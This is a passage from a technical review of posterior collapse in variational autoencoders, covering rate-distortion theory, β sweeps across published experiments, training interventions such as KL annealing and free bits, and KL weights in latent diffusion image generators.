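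Most VAEs in current image generators already use such additions. A perceptual loss compares two images by the features that a pretrained image-recognition network computes from them. An adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell reconstructions from real images. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* examines how both losses affect the rate.

The proof for the perceptual loss assumes that the features of any two images differ by at most L times the difference between their pixels. The squared feature error is then at most L² times the squared pixel error. Any code that keeps the squared pixel error below Δ therefore keeps the squared feature error below L²Δ, so the lowest rate that meets the feature budget L²Δ is no higher than the lowest rate that meets the pixel budget Δ. The proof for the adversarial loss is similar, except that the bound includes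 an added constant. The result also extends to mixtures of neural and pixel losses.

The two rates can also be equal, so the paper adds a case in which the pixel loss requires a strictly higher rate. In this case, each image consists of two independent parts, such as the objects in a scene and the film grain, and the feature loss ignores the grain. A tight enough limit on the pixel loss forces the code to describe the grain, while the same limit on the feature loss does not. Grain is close to the independent features at the start of this section, which need many nats and reduce the error only a little per nat.

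These results compare rates at the same distortion budget, and comparing them at the same β can give a different answer. For example, a feature network that multiplies every pixel by 10 satisfies the assumption with L = 10. After dividing the feature error by L², the two losses have identical rate-distortion curves. Without that division, the feature loss is 100 times larger, so by the rule for units the code collapses at a β 100 times higher. Even when the scales match, one curve can lie below another and still be steeper at some points. The paper therefore leaves the rate at equal β to experiment.

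The experiment trained VAEs on the loss

balanced(λD + (1 − λ) × squared error) + β × KL

where D is a neural loss and λ, which in this formula is not an eigenvalue, is its share of the reconstruction term. The sweep combined five values of λ from 0 to 1 with five values of β: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. It used two architectures, one with a single code vector and 25.2 million parameters and one with a grid of codes and 14.4 million, the design common in image generators. The training images were celebrity faces and Tiny ImageNet, a varied set of small photographs, at 128 × 128 pixels. The neural losses were two perceptual ones, based on different pretrained networks, and an adversarial one.

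In every configuration tested and at all five values of β, the rate at the end of training fell steadily as a neural loss replaced more of the pixel error. The replacement therefore acted like an increase in β.

A different rule for balancing the losses could change how much the rate falls. The balancer in this experiment divides each loss's gradient at the decoder's output by a running average of the gradient's length, so that λ sets the share of the gradient that the neural loss supplies. This keeps the result from being a simple effect of units, but it also means that β no longer weighs the KL against a reconstruction loss measured in nats. With pixel error alone, the balanced gradient has about the same length whether the error is large or small, so training behaves roughly as if the loss were the length of the error instead of its square. A β of 1 in this experiment is therefore not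 comparable to a β of 1 in an ordinary VAE.

Further runs held the rate fixed at 20, 60, 100 or 140 nats by adjusting β during training. At each rate, neural losses spread the information more evenly over the code dimensions, while pixel error concentrated it in a few and left the others close to the prior. The difference was small at 20 nats, where all the dimensions were close to the prior anyway. So the choice of loss also affects partial collapse, even at the same total rate.

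The paper's explanation is that most pixel variance in natural images lies in a few directions, which pixel error forces the code to describe first, while neural losses ignore many of the pixel differences within those directions. This fits the measurements, but the paper's small solvable model does not test it because the model leaves out the uneven variance of the images, which is the proposed cause. In that model, with 16 code dimensions and a fixed decoder, a loss that weights all directions equally gives an even code, and the uneven loss that stands in for a perceptual one gives an uneven code at almost the same rate. The trained networks showed the opposite pattern.

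## Experiments that vary the KL weight in trained networks

To find where real networks lose their codes, researchers train the same network many times with different values of β and record the rate and error of each run. Sweeps from 2016 and 2018 showed clear collapse points, but at very different values of β. A classifier lost its code at a β about a hundred times lower than the ideal analysis predicts, while autoencoders with strong decoders lost theirs almost exactly at the predicted value of 1.

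### A digit classifier (2016)

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST to minimise the average of −log p(y|z) plus βR. The encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and produced a 256-dimensional Gaussian code. The decoder was a linear classifier that turned a sampled code into ten class probabilities, and the prior was a fixed standard Gaussian. They trained five networks at each β.

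A little compression reduced the share of test images misclassified from 1.38%, for an ordinary network without a noisy code, to 1.13% at β = 0.001. When β was much smaller, the encoder's noise shrank towards zero and the network overfitted. The best results came at β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits (7 to 70 nats).

The error rose sharply above β ≈ 0.01. Alemi and colleagues explain that the code then had less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits (2.30 nats) of information about the image, the minimum needed to distinguish ten equally likely classes.

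A repeat of the sweep used a two-dimensional code, which can be plotted. Each image appears as an ellipse that shows the spread of its code. As β rose, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them, and ellipses from different classes began to overlap. At β = 0.1 the network still classified well, although images of the same digit had become hard to tell apart. Beyond a critical value of β, the code collapsed and lost essentially all information about the class.

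The same method worked on ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The input was 1,536 features that a pretrained network had computed from each photograph. The best accuracy was 80.12%, at β = 0.01, with a code of about 45 bits. At β = 0, the accuracy was 78.87%, with a code of more than 10,000 bits.

Compression also made the classifiers harder to fool. In one test on 30 photographs, an attacker changed the pixels slightly to make the network classify each one as a soccer ball. The attack succeeded on all 30 against the uncompressed network and on 17 against the one trained at β = 0.01. The attack also needed changes nearly seven times as large, on average, against the compressed network. When the attack failed, the compressed network still often gave a wrong answer.

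### Why the classifier failed at 0.01 instead of 1

A digit determines its label almost perfectly, and Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that in this case the best code contains the whole label at any β below 1. The 2016 explanation shows why the error must rise once the rate is below 2.30 nats, but not why the rate falls so far at β ≈ 0.01, where the best code should still contain the whole label.

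The mismatch between the codes and the fixed prior cannot explain a failure at β = 0.01. Ten separate clusters of codes fit a single Gaussian badly, and the rate includes this mismatch. Suppose the encoder places the means of the ten classes 6 units from one another and keeps the noise at s = 1. The rate is then 8.1 nats, of which at most 2.30 are information. A linear decoder misclassifies about 1% of these codes and has a distortion of about 0.03 nats. At β = 0.01, the loss is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11 nats, compared with 2.30 for an empty code. The clustered code has the lower loss up to β = 0.28.

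A code whose ten means differ only slightly can lower the loss at even higher values of β. For equally common classes, it has a lower loss than an empty code at any β below 1, even with the linear decoder and the fixed prior. The best network of this kind therefore keeps some information up to the ideal boundary at β = 1, but too little to classify well near it.

Limited networks are a second possible explanation, because they have the same effect as label noise, which Wu and colleagues found to lower the threshold. But at their best, these networks misclassified only about 1.1% of the test images. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the threshold would be about 0.98, by the rule that it equals the squared correlation.

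That leaves the training process. In the ideal analysis the size of the code doesn't matter, yet the two-dimensional code still worked at ten times the β at which the 256-dimensional one began to fail. The size of the KL term at the start of training might be responsible. If the encoder starts with s = 0.5 in every dimension, the KL is 0.32 nats per dimension, or 81 nats for 256 dimensions and 0.6 for two. At β = 0.1, the larger code has a penalty of 8.1 nats, more than three times the most that encoding the label can reduce the loss. The first training steps would then mostly push the code towards the prior. This explanation is uncertain, because a network in that state should in principle recover, as a faint code still lowers the loss. The encoders also differed in that only the two-dimensional one could correlate its noise across dimensions.

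Other experiments have come much closer to the theory. Kolchinsky and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measured thresholds on handwritten digits that were at least 45% of the predicted values. A hundredfold gap is therefore not typical of bottleneck classifiers, and the 2016 value of 0.01 is not a reliable general estimate of where they fail.

### Twelve autoencoder architectures (2018)

In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi and colleagues ran a similar sweep for VAEs on a version of MNIST in which every pixel is black or white. They combined two encoders, two decoders and three priors into 12 architectures. The simple encoder produced a 64-dimensional Gaussian code, and the complex one passed that code through four learned transformations. The simple decoder was an ordinary convolutional network, and the powerful one was PixelCNN++, which is autoregressive. The priors were a fixed Gaussian, a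 learned autoregressive distribution, and a learned mixture called the VampPrior.

The 209 reported runs used β values between 0.1 and 10. Some used KL annealing, which starts training with a low KL weight and raises it to its final value.

A model with a rate of zero had the lowest R + D, 80.2 nats. R + D cannot be lower than the entropy of the data, so the entropy is at most about 80.2 nats. The choice of decoder mattered most at low rates, where the simple decoder did consistently worse. At rates above 22 nats the two decoders reached about the same distortion. Changing the encoder or the prior had no consistent effect.

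The table gives results for one architecture, with the simple encoder, PixelCNN++ and the VampPrior, at four values of β. All four runs used annealing, and the figures are in nats.

| β | Rate R | Distortion D | R + D | What the reconstructions keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The digit and its style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The digit and its stroke width |
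| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing |

At β = 1.1, the model reconstructed an image of an 8 as a 3. The new digits it generated still looked good, because the decoder had learned to draw digits without a code.

Between β = 1 and β = 1.1 the rate fell from 6.2 nats to almost zero and the distortion rose by 6.5 nats, so R + D rose by only 0.3. The code had therefore reduced distortion by about 1.05 nats for each nat of rate. At β = 1 this is just enough to keep the code, because the 6.5-nat reduction exceeds the penalty of 6.2. At β = 1.1 the penalty on the same code would be 6.8 nats, so the empty code is better. Given the rounding in the published figures, the break-even β lies between 1.02 and 1.07.

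This is close to the ideal boundary of 1 because the decoder is close to ideal. Without a code, the decoder reaches a distortion of 80.6 nats, only 0.4 above the best R + D in the sweep. A code can therefore reduce distortion by little more than the information it contains.

At low β the models were much further from the ideal line. The images have at most about 80.2 nats of entropy, so the code cannot contain more information about them than that. At β = 0.1 the rate was 156 nats, so at least about 76 of those must come from mismatch between the prior and the average code. Samples from this model's prior looked very poor. Alemi and colleagues found it surprising that none of the 12 architectures could efficiently combine a high rate with a low distortion, and they suggested that better priors were needed.

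The two low-β runs also show that training does not always find the model that minimizes its loss. The model trained at β = 0.1 has a loss of D + βR = 4.8 + 15.6 = 20.4 nats. The model trained at β = 0.15 would have a loss of 8.1 + 12.0 = 20.1 nats at β = 0.1. The difference is small, but it means the measured points do not lie exactly on the theoretical curve.

Alemi and colleagues also compared all 12 architectures at β = 1, the ordinary VAE. No model with PixelCNN++ used its code, while most of the others encoded both the digit and its fine details. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether one architecture or none fell in between, with a small code that recorded mainly the digit. For strong decoders, they proposed setting β below 1, which is simpler than redesigning the network.

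Alemi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with similar results. The best model had R + D = 90.37 nats and a rate of only 0.77 nats. Another 13 models came within 0.9 nats of that total, and across all 14 the rate ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. Because models with nearly the same loss could have such different rates, they asked other researchers to report R and D separately.

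Training towards a target rate is another way to avoid collapse, and it recovered the hidden variable in Alemi and colleagues' small artificial dataset. They argue that a reasonable target is usually easy to guess for a real dataset, but they did not test this on the digits.

### A collapse point predicted from the data

The experiments so far find the collapse point after training. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed noise variance σ², that point should be predictable from the data alone, as the β at which βσ² equals the largest eigenvalue. Lucas and colleagues confirmed the general trend in nonlinear networks but did not test the exact value. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the exact point.

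The first test used 256,000 samples of eight-dimensional Gaussian data, with eigenvalues falling from 1 to 0.5, and a VAE with four code dimensions. The other two used real images, shrunk to 8 × 8 grey pixels and standardised. One used small photographs from CIFAR-10 and the other used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Both image models had eight code dimensions.

They varied σ² with β = 1 for the synthetic data and CIFAR-10, and varied β with σ² = 1 for Fashion-MNIST. They report that the KL term reached zero at the predicted value each time. They also fitted a smooth curve to the KL term below each predicted threshold. The point where each curve reaches zero gives a more precise comparison.

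| Data | Networks | Predicted threshold | Fitted curve reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Fully connected | σ² = 1 | σ² = 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | σ² = 23.78 | σ² = 21.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | β = 22.15 | β = 21.9 |

The transition seems to come about 8% early for CIFAR-10 and about 1% early for Fashion-MNIST. Rounding in the formulas' coefficients leaves a range of about 21.3 to 22.7 for CIFAR-10 and 21.0 to 22.9 for Fashion-MNIST. The fitted curves also only summarise the measurements, so a small error in their shape would shift the zero.

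A gap of 8% corresponds to very little information. At σ² = 21.9, the Gaussian formula gives a code of 0.04 nats for the strongest direction in CIFAR-10. A sweep can therefore locate the collapse point only as precisely as it can distinguish a few hundredths of a nat from zero.

On the synthetic data, the whole fitted curve can be checked against the Gaussian formula. At σ² = 0.5, the formula gives a total rate of 1.09 nats for the four strongest directions, and the fitted curve gives 1.11. At σ² = 0.8, the values are 0.18 and 0.19. The networks were nonlinear and could have found a different solution, but they ended up very close to the best one for Gaussian data.

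As σ² rose, the encoder's spread reached the prior's value of 1 at a different point for each code dimension, so the dimensions did not all collapse together. The Gaussian model predicts this partial collapse when the eigenvalues differ.

### Does the criterion hold for any architecture?

Li and colleagues say their criterion does not depend on the architecture, and they used convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST to support this. They derived the criterion by checking whether any small change to the collapsed networks would lower the loss.

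The possible changes to the encoder and decoder can be written as sums of polynomials, and only two kinds matter. In the first, the encoder's mean shifts in proportion to the input, and the decoder responds in proportion to the code. In the second, the encoder's spread changes with the input, and the decoder responds to the square of the code. Each lowers the loss only when the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance exceeds βσ², so nonlinear networks do not change the point at which the collapsed state becomes stable. The derivation assumes Gaussian data, but the relevant terms depend only on the covariance, so this part of the result also holds for other data.

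The criterion holds for "any architecture" in the sense that the encoder and decoder can contain different networks, but the decoder's probability distribution must have a particular form. Clapham and colleagues note that the analysis assumes a Gaussian decoder and a standard Gaussian prior. It also needs a fixed noise variance that is the same for every pixel. PixelCNN++ breaks these assumptions, and its code disappeared between β = 1 and β = 1.1. The linear model of Vu and colleagues, which learns its full noise covariance, loses its code just above β = 1 whatever the eigenvalues are.

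Another limit is that a stable collapsed state need not be the best one when the data are not Gaussian, so the best collapse point can lie above the criterion by an amount that depends on the data. For a feature with only two values, ideal networks can keep a code up to a β about 1.12 times the eigenvalue threshold if the rarer value appears in 30% of the images, and 2.0 times the threshold if it appears in 10%. The criterion's good agreement with results on small, standardised images suggests that rare features did not dominate them, but it may be less accurate for data with rare, large deviations.

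The sweeps were also not designed to detect a better state than collapse above the threshold. A suitable test would be to train a model at a low β until it has an informative code, then raise β slowly past the predicted threshold. If the code survives and has a lower loss than an empty one, the predicted threshold marks only where the collapsed state becomes stable. Li and colleagues report no such run, but they say that a fuller theory would need to describe the other solutions and their stability.

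Networks can also stay collapsed below the threshold. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019) showed in *The Usual Suspects?* that a VAE with a nonlinear decoder can have a collapsed state that is a poor local minimum, even when the model learns its noise variance. With a linear decoder, the collapsed state in their analysis is only a saddle point, which training can leave because some small change lowers the loss. They argue that the strength of the KL term does not directly cause these poor minima.

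Linear models avoid both difficulties. In *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) followed the training of a linear VAE on data with variance ρ + η along one direction and η along the others. The informative solution is stable when β is below ρ + η, and the collapsed one when β is above it. They conclude that gradient descent with small enough steps can reach the global optimum. In this model, the collapsed solution becomes stable at the same β at which it becomes optimal. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest this is nearly true for some nonlinear networks, but it is not guaranteed for all of them.

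### Other sweeps from 2026

Three later sweeps used different data and decoders, and none found full collapse just above β = 1 in networks trained on images.

Clapham and colleagues trained β-VAEs with ten code dimensions at β = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, on three image sets with three runs per setting. On MNIST, all ten dimensions stayed active in all 15 runs, even at β = 16. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, 14 of the 15 runs had a clear split between active and collapsed dimensions. On the third set, images of white 2D shapes, 8 of the 15 runs had such a split.

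With 128 code dimensions on MNIST, all but about 11 collapsed. Clapham and colleagues conclude that partial collapse comes from surplus capacity and is not an intrinsic property of the dataset. But their own comparison shows that the data matter too. With the same values of β, models with ten dimensions kept all of them on MNIST but often lost some on the other two datasets. In the Gaussian model, both effects follow from the number of directions worth encoding.

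A medical application directly tests the claim that code size does not matter. *Glioma IDH Classification via CVAE* (2026) describes a conditional VAE, which also receives a label, trained on Raman spectra of brain tumours. These spectra measure the light that a tissue sample scatters. The model had a 32-dimensional code and was trained at several values of β, and a dimension counted as active if its KL term exceeded 0.01 nats. The number of active dimensions fell as β rose, and most dimensions collapsed at every β tested. The highest count in any of the five test splits was 13 of 32, at β = 0.25.

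At β = 0.5, models with 16, 32 and 64 code dimensions all had about three to five active dimensions. This supports the Gaussian model's prediction that adding dimensions does not add information, and gives no reason to lower β as the code grows. Heavy collapse at β below 1 is consistent with the other sweeps, because the β at which a direction drops out depends on the scale of the spectra and on how the software averages the loss.

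In the third sweep, by Vu and colleagues, image models lost disentanglement gradually at large β rather than abruptly above 1. The decline was strongest on the dataset of real photographs.

Vu and colleagues treat the gradual decline as a weaker form of the collapse in their theorem, but the difference in decoders offers a simpler explanation. With a separate probability for each pixel, factors that change different numbers of pixels should drop out at different values of β, so a score averaged over all of them would fall gradually. The scores measure how neatly the code separates the factors, not how much information it holds, so they cannot show at which β each code became empty.

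## Experiments that change the training procedure

A sweep over β changes the loss, so when a run collapses, the cause is unclear. A code that carries no information may be the best solution at that β, or training may have missed a better one. Researchers can distinguish these cases by keeping the final loss fixed and changing only the training procedure.

On the information account, collapse is the best solution once β passes the collapse point, so a different training procedure should also end in an empty code, or in a code with a higher loss than the collapsed state. On the rival account, training gets stuck in the collapsed state. *The Usual Suspects?* attributes this at least partly to bad local minima of deep autoencoders, and other researchers blame the order in which the two networks learn. If they are right, a better training procedure should lead to a code with a lower final loss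 than the collapsed state. Experiments therefore need to compare final losses as well as check whether a code survives.

Some interventions change the final loss too. A surviving code then shows only that the new loss favours one.

### Raising the KL weight gradually

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained a VAE on sentences, using LSTMs (recurrent networks that process one word at a time) as the encoder and decoder. Almost every run with ordinary training ended with a KL term of zero. Their explanation is that the decoder can predict each word from the previous ones, so it improves quickly without the code. Once it ignores the code, almost no gradient reaches the encoder, and the collapse persists.

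"Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" uses KL annealing, which raises the KL weight from 0 to 1 during training, so the final loss is the ordinary one. It also uses word dropout, which hides some of the previous words from the decoder during training. Because word dropout weakens the decoder and changes the training loss, the combination does not test the effect of annealing alone.

On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, the VAE had a test loss of 101 nats per sentence, including a KL term of 2, while a language model without a code had a loss of 100. On the training sentences, the VAE had the lower loss, at 98 against 100. When the decoder saw no previous words, the VAE's test loss was 125, including 15 of KL, against 135 for the equivalent language model. The code reduced distortion by about 1.7 nats per nat of KL with this weak decoder, but by only about 0.5 with the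 ordinary one. The test results fit the information account, because a code that saves only half a nat of distortion per nat of KL raises the total loss at β = 1.

*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) reports that annealing usually needs word dropout or early stopping, because without them the KL term still vanishes as the weight reaches 1. Lucas and colleagues also found that collapse typically returns when ordinary training resumes.

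The speed of annealing matters, however. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, raised the weight from 0 to 1 over different numbers of training steps. On text from Yahoo, the final KL term was zero after 30,000 steps of annealing, 0.7 nats after 50,000, 4.3 after 100,000 and 7.8 after 120,000. The estimated negative log-likelihood fell from 328.4 to 327.5 nats. All four runs ended with the same loss function, so the annealing schedule determined whether the model used the latent code. The best schedule varied between datasets.

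A more recent example is *GENSR* (2026), a model that searches for equations to fit data. Its KL weight rose from 0 to 1 over the first half of training and stayed there, and the KL term settled above zero. Annealing may not be the only reason, because the model also kept updating its prior, which the paper suggests may have helped prevent collapse.

### Extra encoder updates

He et al. proposed a more specific cause of collapse. At β = 1, the loss includes the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. Early in training, the decoder begins to use the code, which moves the true posterior away from the prior. If the encoder is slow to follow, the divergence grows. The decoder can reduce it by ignoring the code again, which brings the posterior back to the prior. They saw this sequence in a small VAE with a one-dimensional code, trained on artificial sentences.

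One method updates the encoder repeatedly before each decoder update, usually 30 to 100 times, until the loss stops improving. It switches to ordinary training when the information in the code stops rising on validation data, usually within five epochs. The final loss is unchanged. Training took two to four times as long as for an ordinary VAE.

The experiments used Yahoo text and Yelp reviews, with a 32-dimensional code and five runs per setting. The table gives the average test loss at β = 1 in nats, with the KL term in brackets. In the annealed runs, the KL weight rose over the first ten epochs.

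| Model | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 328.0 | 358.1 |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.1 (0.0) | 358.5 (0.0) |
| Annealing | 328.8 (0.0) | 358.1 (0.0) |
| Extra encoder updates | 329.8 (5.6) | 357.9 (3.4) |
| Both | 328.4 (5.7) | 357.2 (3.8) |

The extra updates prevented collapse on both datasets, but their effect on the loss differed. On Yelp, combining them with annealing gave a loss 0.9 nats below that of the best model with an empty code, so the ordinary VAE had missed a better solution. On Yahoo, the extra updates alone gave a higher loss than the collapsed VAEs. Adding annealing brought the loss below that of the collapsed VAEs, but the language model's loss was still 0.4 nats lower. A VAE that ignores its code can match that language model, so the Yahoo results do not show that collapse itself prevented a lower loss.

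He and colleagues emphasise a tighter estimate of the likelihood, on which their method does better on both datasets. On Yahoo, the estimate is 326.7 nats for the combined method and 328.0 for the language model. It corrects for much of the encoder's mismatch with the true posterior, which the training loss includes in full. The code therefore improved the generative model, even though it did not improve the training loss.

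On Yelp, every model still collapsed when the encoder's learning rate was two to six times the decoder's. At eight times or more, the KL term exploded.

### Linear models in which the route does not matter

The training procedure has much less influence in linear VAEs. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* studies a model with decoder noise variance 1, trained on data with variance ρ + η along one signal direction and background noise of variance η along all others. Training ends in collapse once β exceeds ρ + η, however long it runs.

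The paper also studies annealing towards β = 1, with the weight following tanh(γt), where t is training time and γ the annealing rate. The model reaches the same final state as it would with β = 1 from the start, but at a different speed. A well-chosen γ shortens training, while a very small one prolongs it because the weight approaches 1 so slowly that it limits how fast the model converges. When ρ, η and the learning rate are all 1, the paper's formula gives slower convergence for γ below about 0.19.

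In a linear VAE, annealing cannot prevent collapse if the final KL weight is above the threshold. Below the threshold, the collapsed state is unstable, so training doesn't get stuck there even without annealing. The text models are nonlinear, so they can get stuck in a collapsed state below the threshold.

Extra code dimensions are harmful at low β. Suppose the data have one signal direction and the code has two dimensions. When β is below η, the second dimension encodes background noise, so its collapse would be desirable. With ρ = η = 1 and β = 0.5, the formulas give a signal recovery error of 0.05 for a one-dimensional code and 0.55 for a two-dimensional code. At β = η, the error is zero for both, although the two-dimensional code takes much longer to converge.

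In a companion analysis, *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) also accounted for the size of the dataset. They calculated the best solution when the number of examples and the number of data dimensions are both large and their ratio is fixed. The loss also included weight decay, a penalty on large network weights. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations with 5,000 dimensions closely matched their results.

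The β threshold for collapse stayed at ρ + η however much data the model had. Below it, a larger β required more examples per dimension before the decoder recovered any signal. A model can therefore collapse below the threshold because it has too little data. The collapsed solution still minimizes the training loss, so a different optimization path would not help, but more data would. With ρ = η = 1, the best β was 1.5 for datasets with about 1 to 2.6 examples per dimension and 1 for larger ones.

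Ichikawa and Hukushima then trained nonlinear VAEs on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing and measured the quality of the generated images. Collapse again occurred at large β, and the threshold rose with dataset size.

### Interventions that change the final loss

Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, introduced an allowance of unpenalised KL, known as free bits. In the common form, which *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) gives, the KL term of each code dimension becomes

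max(KL, a)

where a is the allowance in nats. Below a, extra information adds nothing to the loss. Above it, each nat has the usual penalty. Kingma and colleagues trained a VAE with 24 layers of codes on small photographs and found that a positive allowance avoided "undesirable stable equilibria" and made fuller use of the layers.

A code that survives under free bits does not show that the ordinary loss had a better solution than collapse. For example, a Gaussian direction with variance 2 collapses under the ordinary loss when β = 4 and σ² = 1. With a free-bits allowance of 0.5 nats, a 0.5-nat code reduces the distortion by 0.63 nats and incurs no penalty, so it lowers the new loss. Under the ordinary loss, the same code would incur a penalty of 2 nats, making the loss 1.37 nats higher than with an empty code.

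The free bits formula does not guarantee that every dimension stays active, although the 2026 paper says it does. A dimension with no information has the same penalty as one at the allowance, so nothing pushes it to carry information unless the decoder benefits.

In *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026), a conditional VAE collapsed despite a low KL weight. The researchers trained it to fill in missing regions of recordings from nerve cells, with a KL weight of 0.05 phased in over the first 30% of training and 0.05 free nats per channel. In both runs, the KL term still ended below the free-nats allowance. They attribute this to the task, because the decoder already receives much of the context through other connections. That may be right, but the context cannot reveal everything about the missing region. An ideal code would reduce distortion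 by about one nat for each nat of KL, so an empty code would not be optimal at β = 0.05. Either the loss was scaled so that 0.05 was a heavier weight than it appears, or the networks failed to find a useful code.

The timing of a free-bits allowance may matter too. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which trains networks on visual puzzles, when the KL of an important part of the code fell to zero, that part never recovered, even with a minimum KL in place. The paper suggests a minimum that starts high and decays to zero. Unlike constant free bits, this would leave the final loss unchanged, so it would be a fair test of the rival account.

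*Generalized Graph Variational Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the KL term with penalties that cannot exceed a ceiling. Near the prior, where training starts, these penalties behave like the KL term, so a large enough weight keeps the code there from the first epoch. The ceiling delayed collapse, but on nine of the ten graphs in the study, every version still collapsed to less than one nat per node at a weight of 10,000.

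*λ-VAE* reduces the noise that the decoder receives but computes the KL term from the original, larger noise. On black-and-white handwritten digits, this raised the number of active dimensions from 14 to 29 out of 30, and the reported loss fell from 97.2 to 78.4 nats. Part of the information in the code is no longer penalised, although the paper describes the training objective as unmodified. At the strongest setting, the paper's formula implies that the decoder's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the penalty assumes about 0.4. This leaves roughly 1.3 nats per dimension unpenalised, or 38 nats over 29 dimensions, which is more than the entire fall in the loss. On a second dataset, images generated from the prior were worse at this setting than at a milder one.

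### Where each account holds

He and colleagues also trained VAEs with a fixed β below 1. On Yahoo, the KL term was 19.1 nats at β = 0.2, 6.3 at 0.4, 0.3 at 0.6 and zero at 0.8. Their other results can be used to estimate the β at which collapse should have begun.

On Yahoo, the combined method's code had a rate of 5.7 nats and a distortion of 322.7 nats, compared with a distortion of 328.0 nats for the language model without a code. The code reduced distortion by 5.3 nats, so it has the lower loss at any β below 5.3/5.7, or 0.93. The same calculation for Yelp gives a threshold of 1.24. These thresholds are rough estimates from test data, and a better code would raise them.

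At β = 0.6 on Yahoo, ordinary training ended at a loss of about 328.8 nats, while the code from the other run would have given a loss of 326.1, so this collapse was a training failure, as the rival account predicts. The same is true at β = 0.8 on both datasets.

These networks therefore have two thresholds for β. On Yahoo, ordinary training stopped finding a substantial code somewhere between β = 0.4 and 0.6, but an empty code became the best solution only at about 0.93 or above. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on the path training takes, so slow annealing or extra encoder updates can help. Above the upper threshold, the information bottleneck account explains collapse, and changing the training path can at most preserve a code with a higher loss than the empty one.

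For text models, the usual β = 1 is close to the upper boundary because a strong decoder gains little from the code. This may explain why the same remedies succeed in some studies and fail in others. In linear VAEs the two boundaries coincide, so the information account is sufficient. The rival account is more likely to explain the digit classifier, which failed at β ≈ 0.01 although its best code should have survived almost to β = 1.

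## KL weights in image generators and robot policies

KL weights in practice range from 0.000001 in image generators to 10 in a widely used family of robot policies. These numbers are not directly comparable because the losses add up their terms differently.

The loss for the policies that Kang tested averages the absolute error over 1,400 numbers and sums the KL over 32 code dimensions. Multiplying that loss by 1,400 turns the average into a sum, so the KL weight of 10 equals 14,000 on a summed loss. *SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator with a KL weight of 0.00001 and a squared error averaged over the 196,608 colour values of a 256 × 256 image. On a summed loss, this weight is about 2 if the KL sum covers the whole code, or 0.008 if the sum covers one position of the 16 × 16 code grid and the software then averages over positions. The paper's formula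 fits both readings. The loss also includes perceptual and adversarial terms, which are not measured in nats, so neither figure gives the exact trade-off between reconstruction error and information.

### Image generators with a second model

Most current image generators are latent diffusion models. A VAE compresses each image into a small grid of codes. A second network, the diffusion model, learns to produce such grids by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The VAE's decoder turns the finished grid into an image.

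The second model, a diffusion model, learns the distribution of the codes, so the KL term no longer has to make them resemble the prior. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, conclude that such systems do not need the KL term. They report that most systems keep it at a tiny weight, such as 0.000001, to protect the reconstructions. Ramanana Rahary, Dufour and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation*, still use this value and describe the term as a light regulariser that keeps the scale and spread of the codes bounded.

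At this weight the encoder adds almost no noise. In a small VAE, Li and colleagues measured a noise variance of about 0.00000001, against 1 for the prior. They explain this with a linear approximation. If the noise on a code dimension has variance s², it raises the squared error by about s²T, where T measures how strongly the decoder's output responds to that dimension. The reconstruction loss therefore always favours less noise, and only the KL term pushes back. Combining s²T with the KL formula for one Gaussian dimension gives a balance at

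s² = β/(2T + β)

so the noise vanishes as β approaches zero. Li and colleagues call this variance collapse. It is the opposite of posterior collapse, where s returns to 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained a VAE and a diffusion model together for 80 epochs on ImageNet photographs and measured how the KL weight affected both. The scores in the table use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a pretrained network represents them, and lower is better. PSNR measures the pixel accuracy of the reconstructions in decibels, and higher is better. The noise column gives the standard deviation implied by the paper's average log-variance.

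| KL weight | Noise in the code | Generation FID | Reconstruction FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 3.91 | 0.34 | 27.59 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 2.48 | 0.39 | 27.33 |
| 0.000003 | 0.01 | 1.94 | 0.44 | 26.98 |
| 0.00001 | 0.03 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 26.05 |
| 0.00003 | 0.12 | 1.86 | 0.87 | 24.83 |
| 0.0001 | 0.34 | 2.76 | 1.46 | 22.08 |

Every increase in the weight made the reconstructions worse. Generation improved until the weight reached 0.00001, then deteriorated. At that weight, the squared error was already about 40% higher than with no KL term. The gap between 1.69 and 1.86 is about 10%. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.3% for the variation in this score between random seeds, so the optimum is unlikely to be due to chance.

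All of these models are far from posterior collapse. If the codes match the prior on average, the KL of a dimension is minus half its average log-variance. That gives 3.4 nats per dimension at the best KL weight and 1.07 nats at the heaviest.

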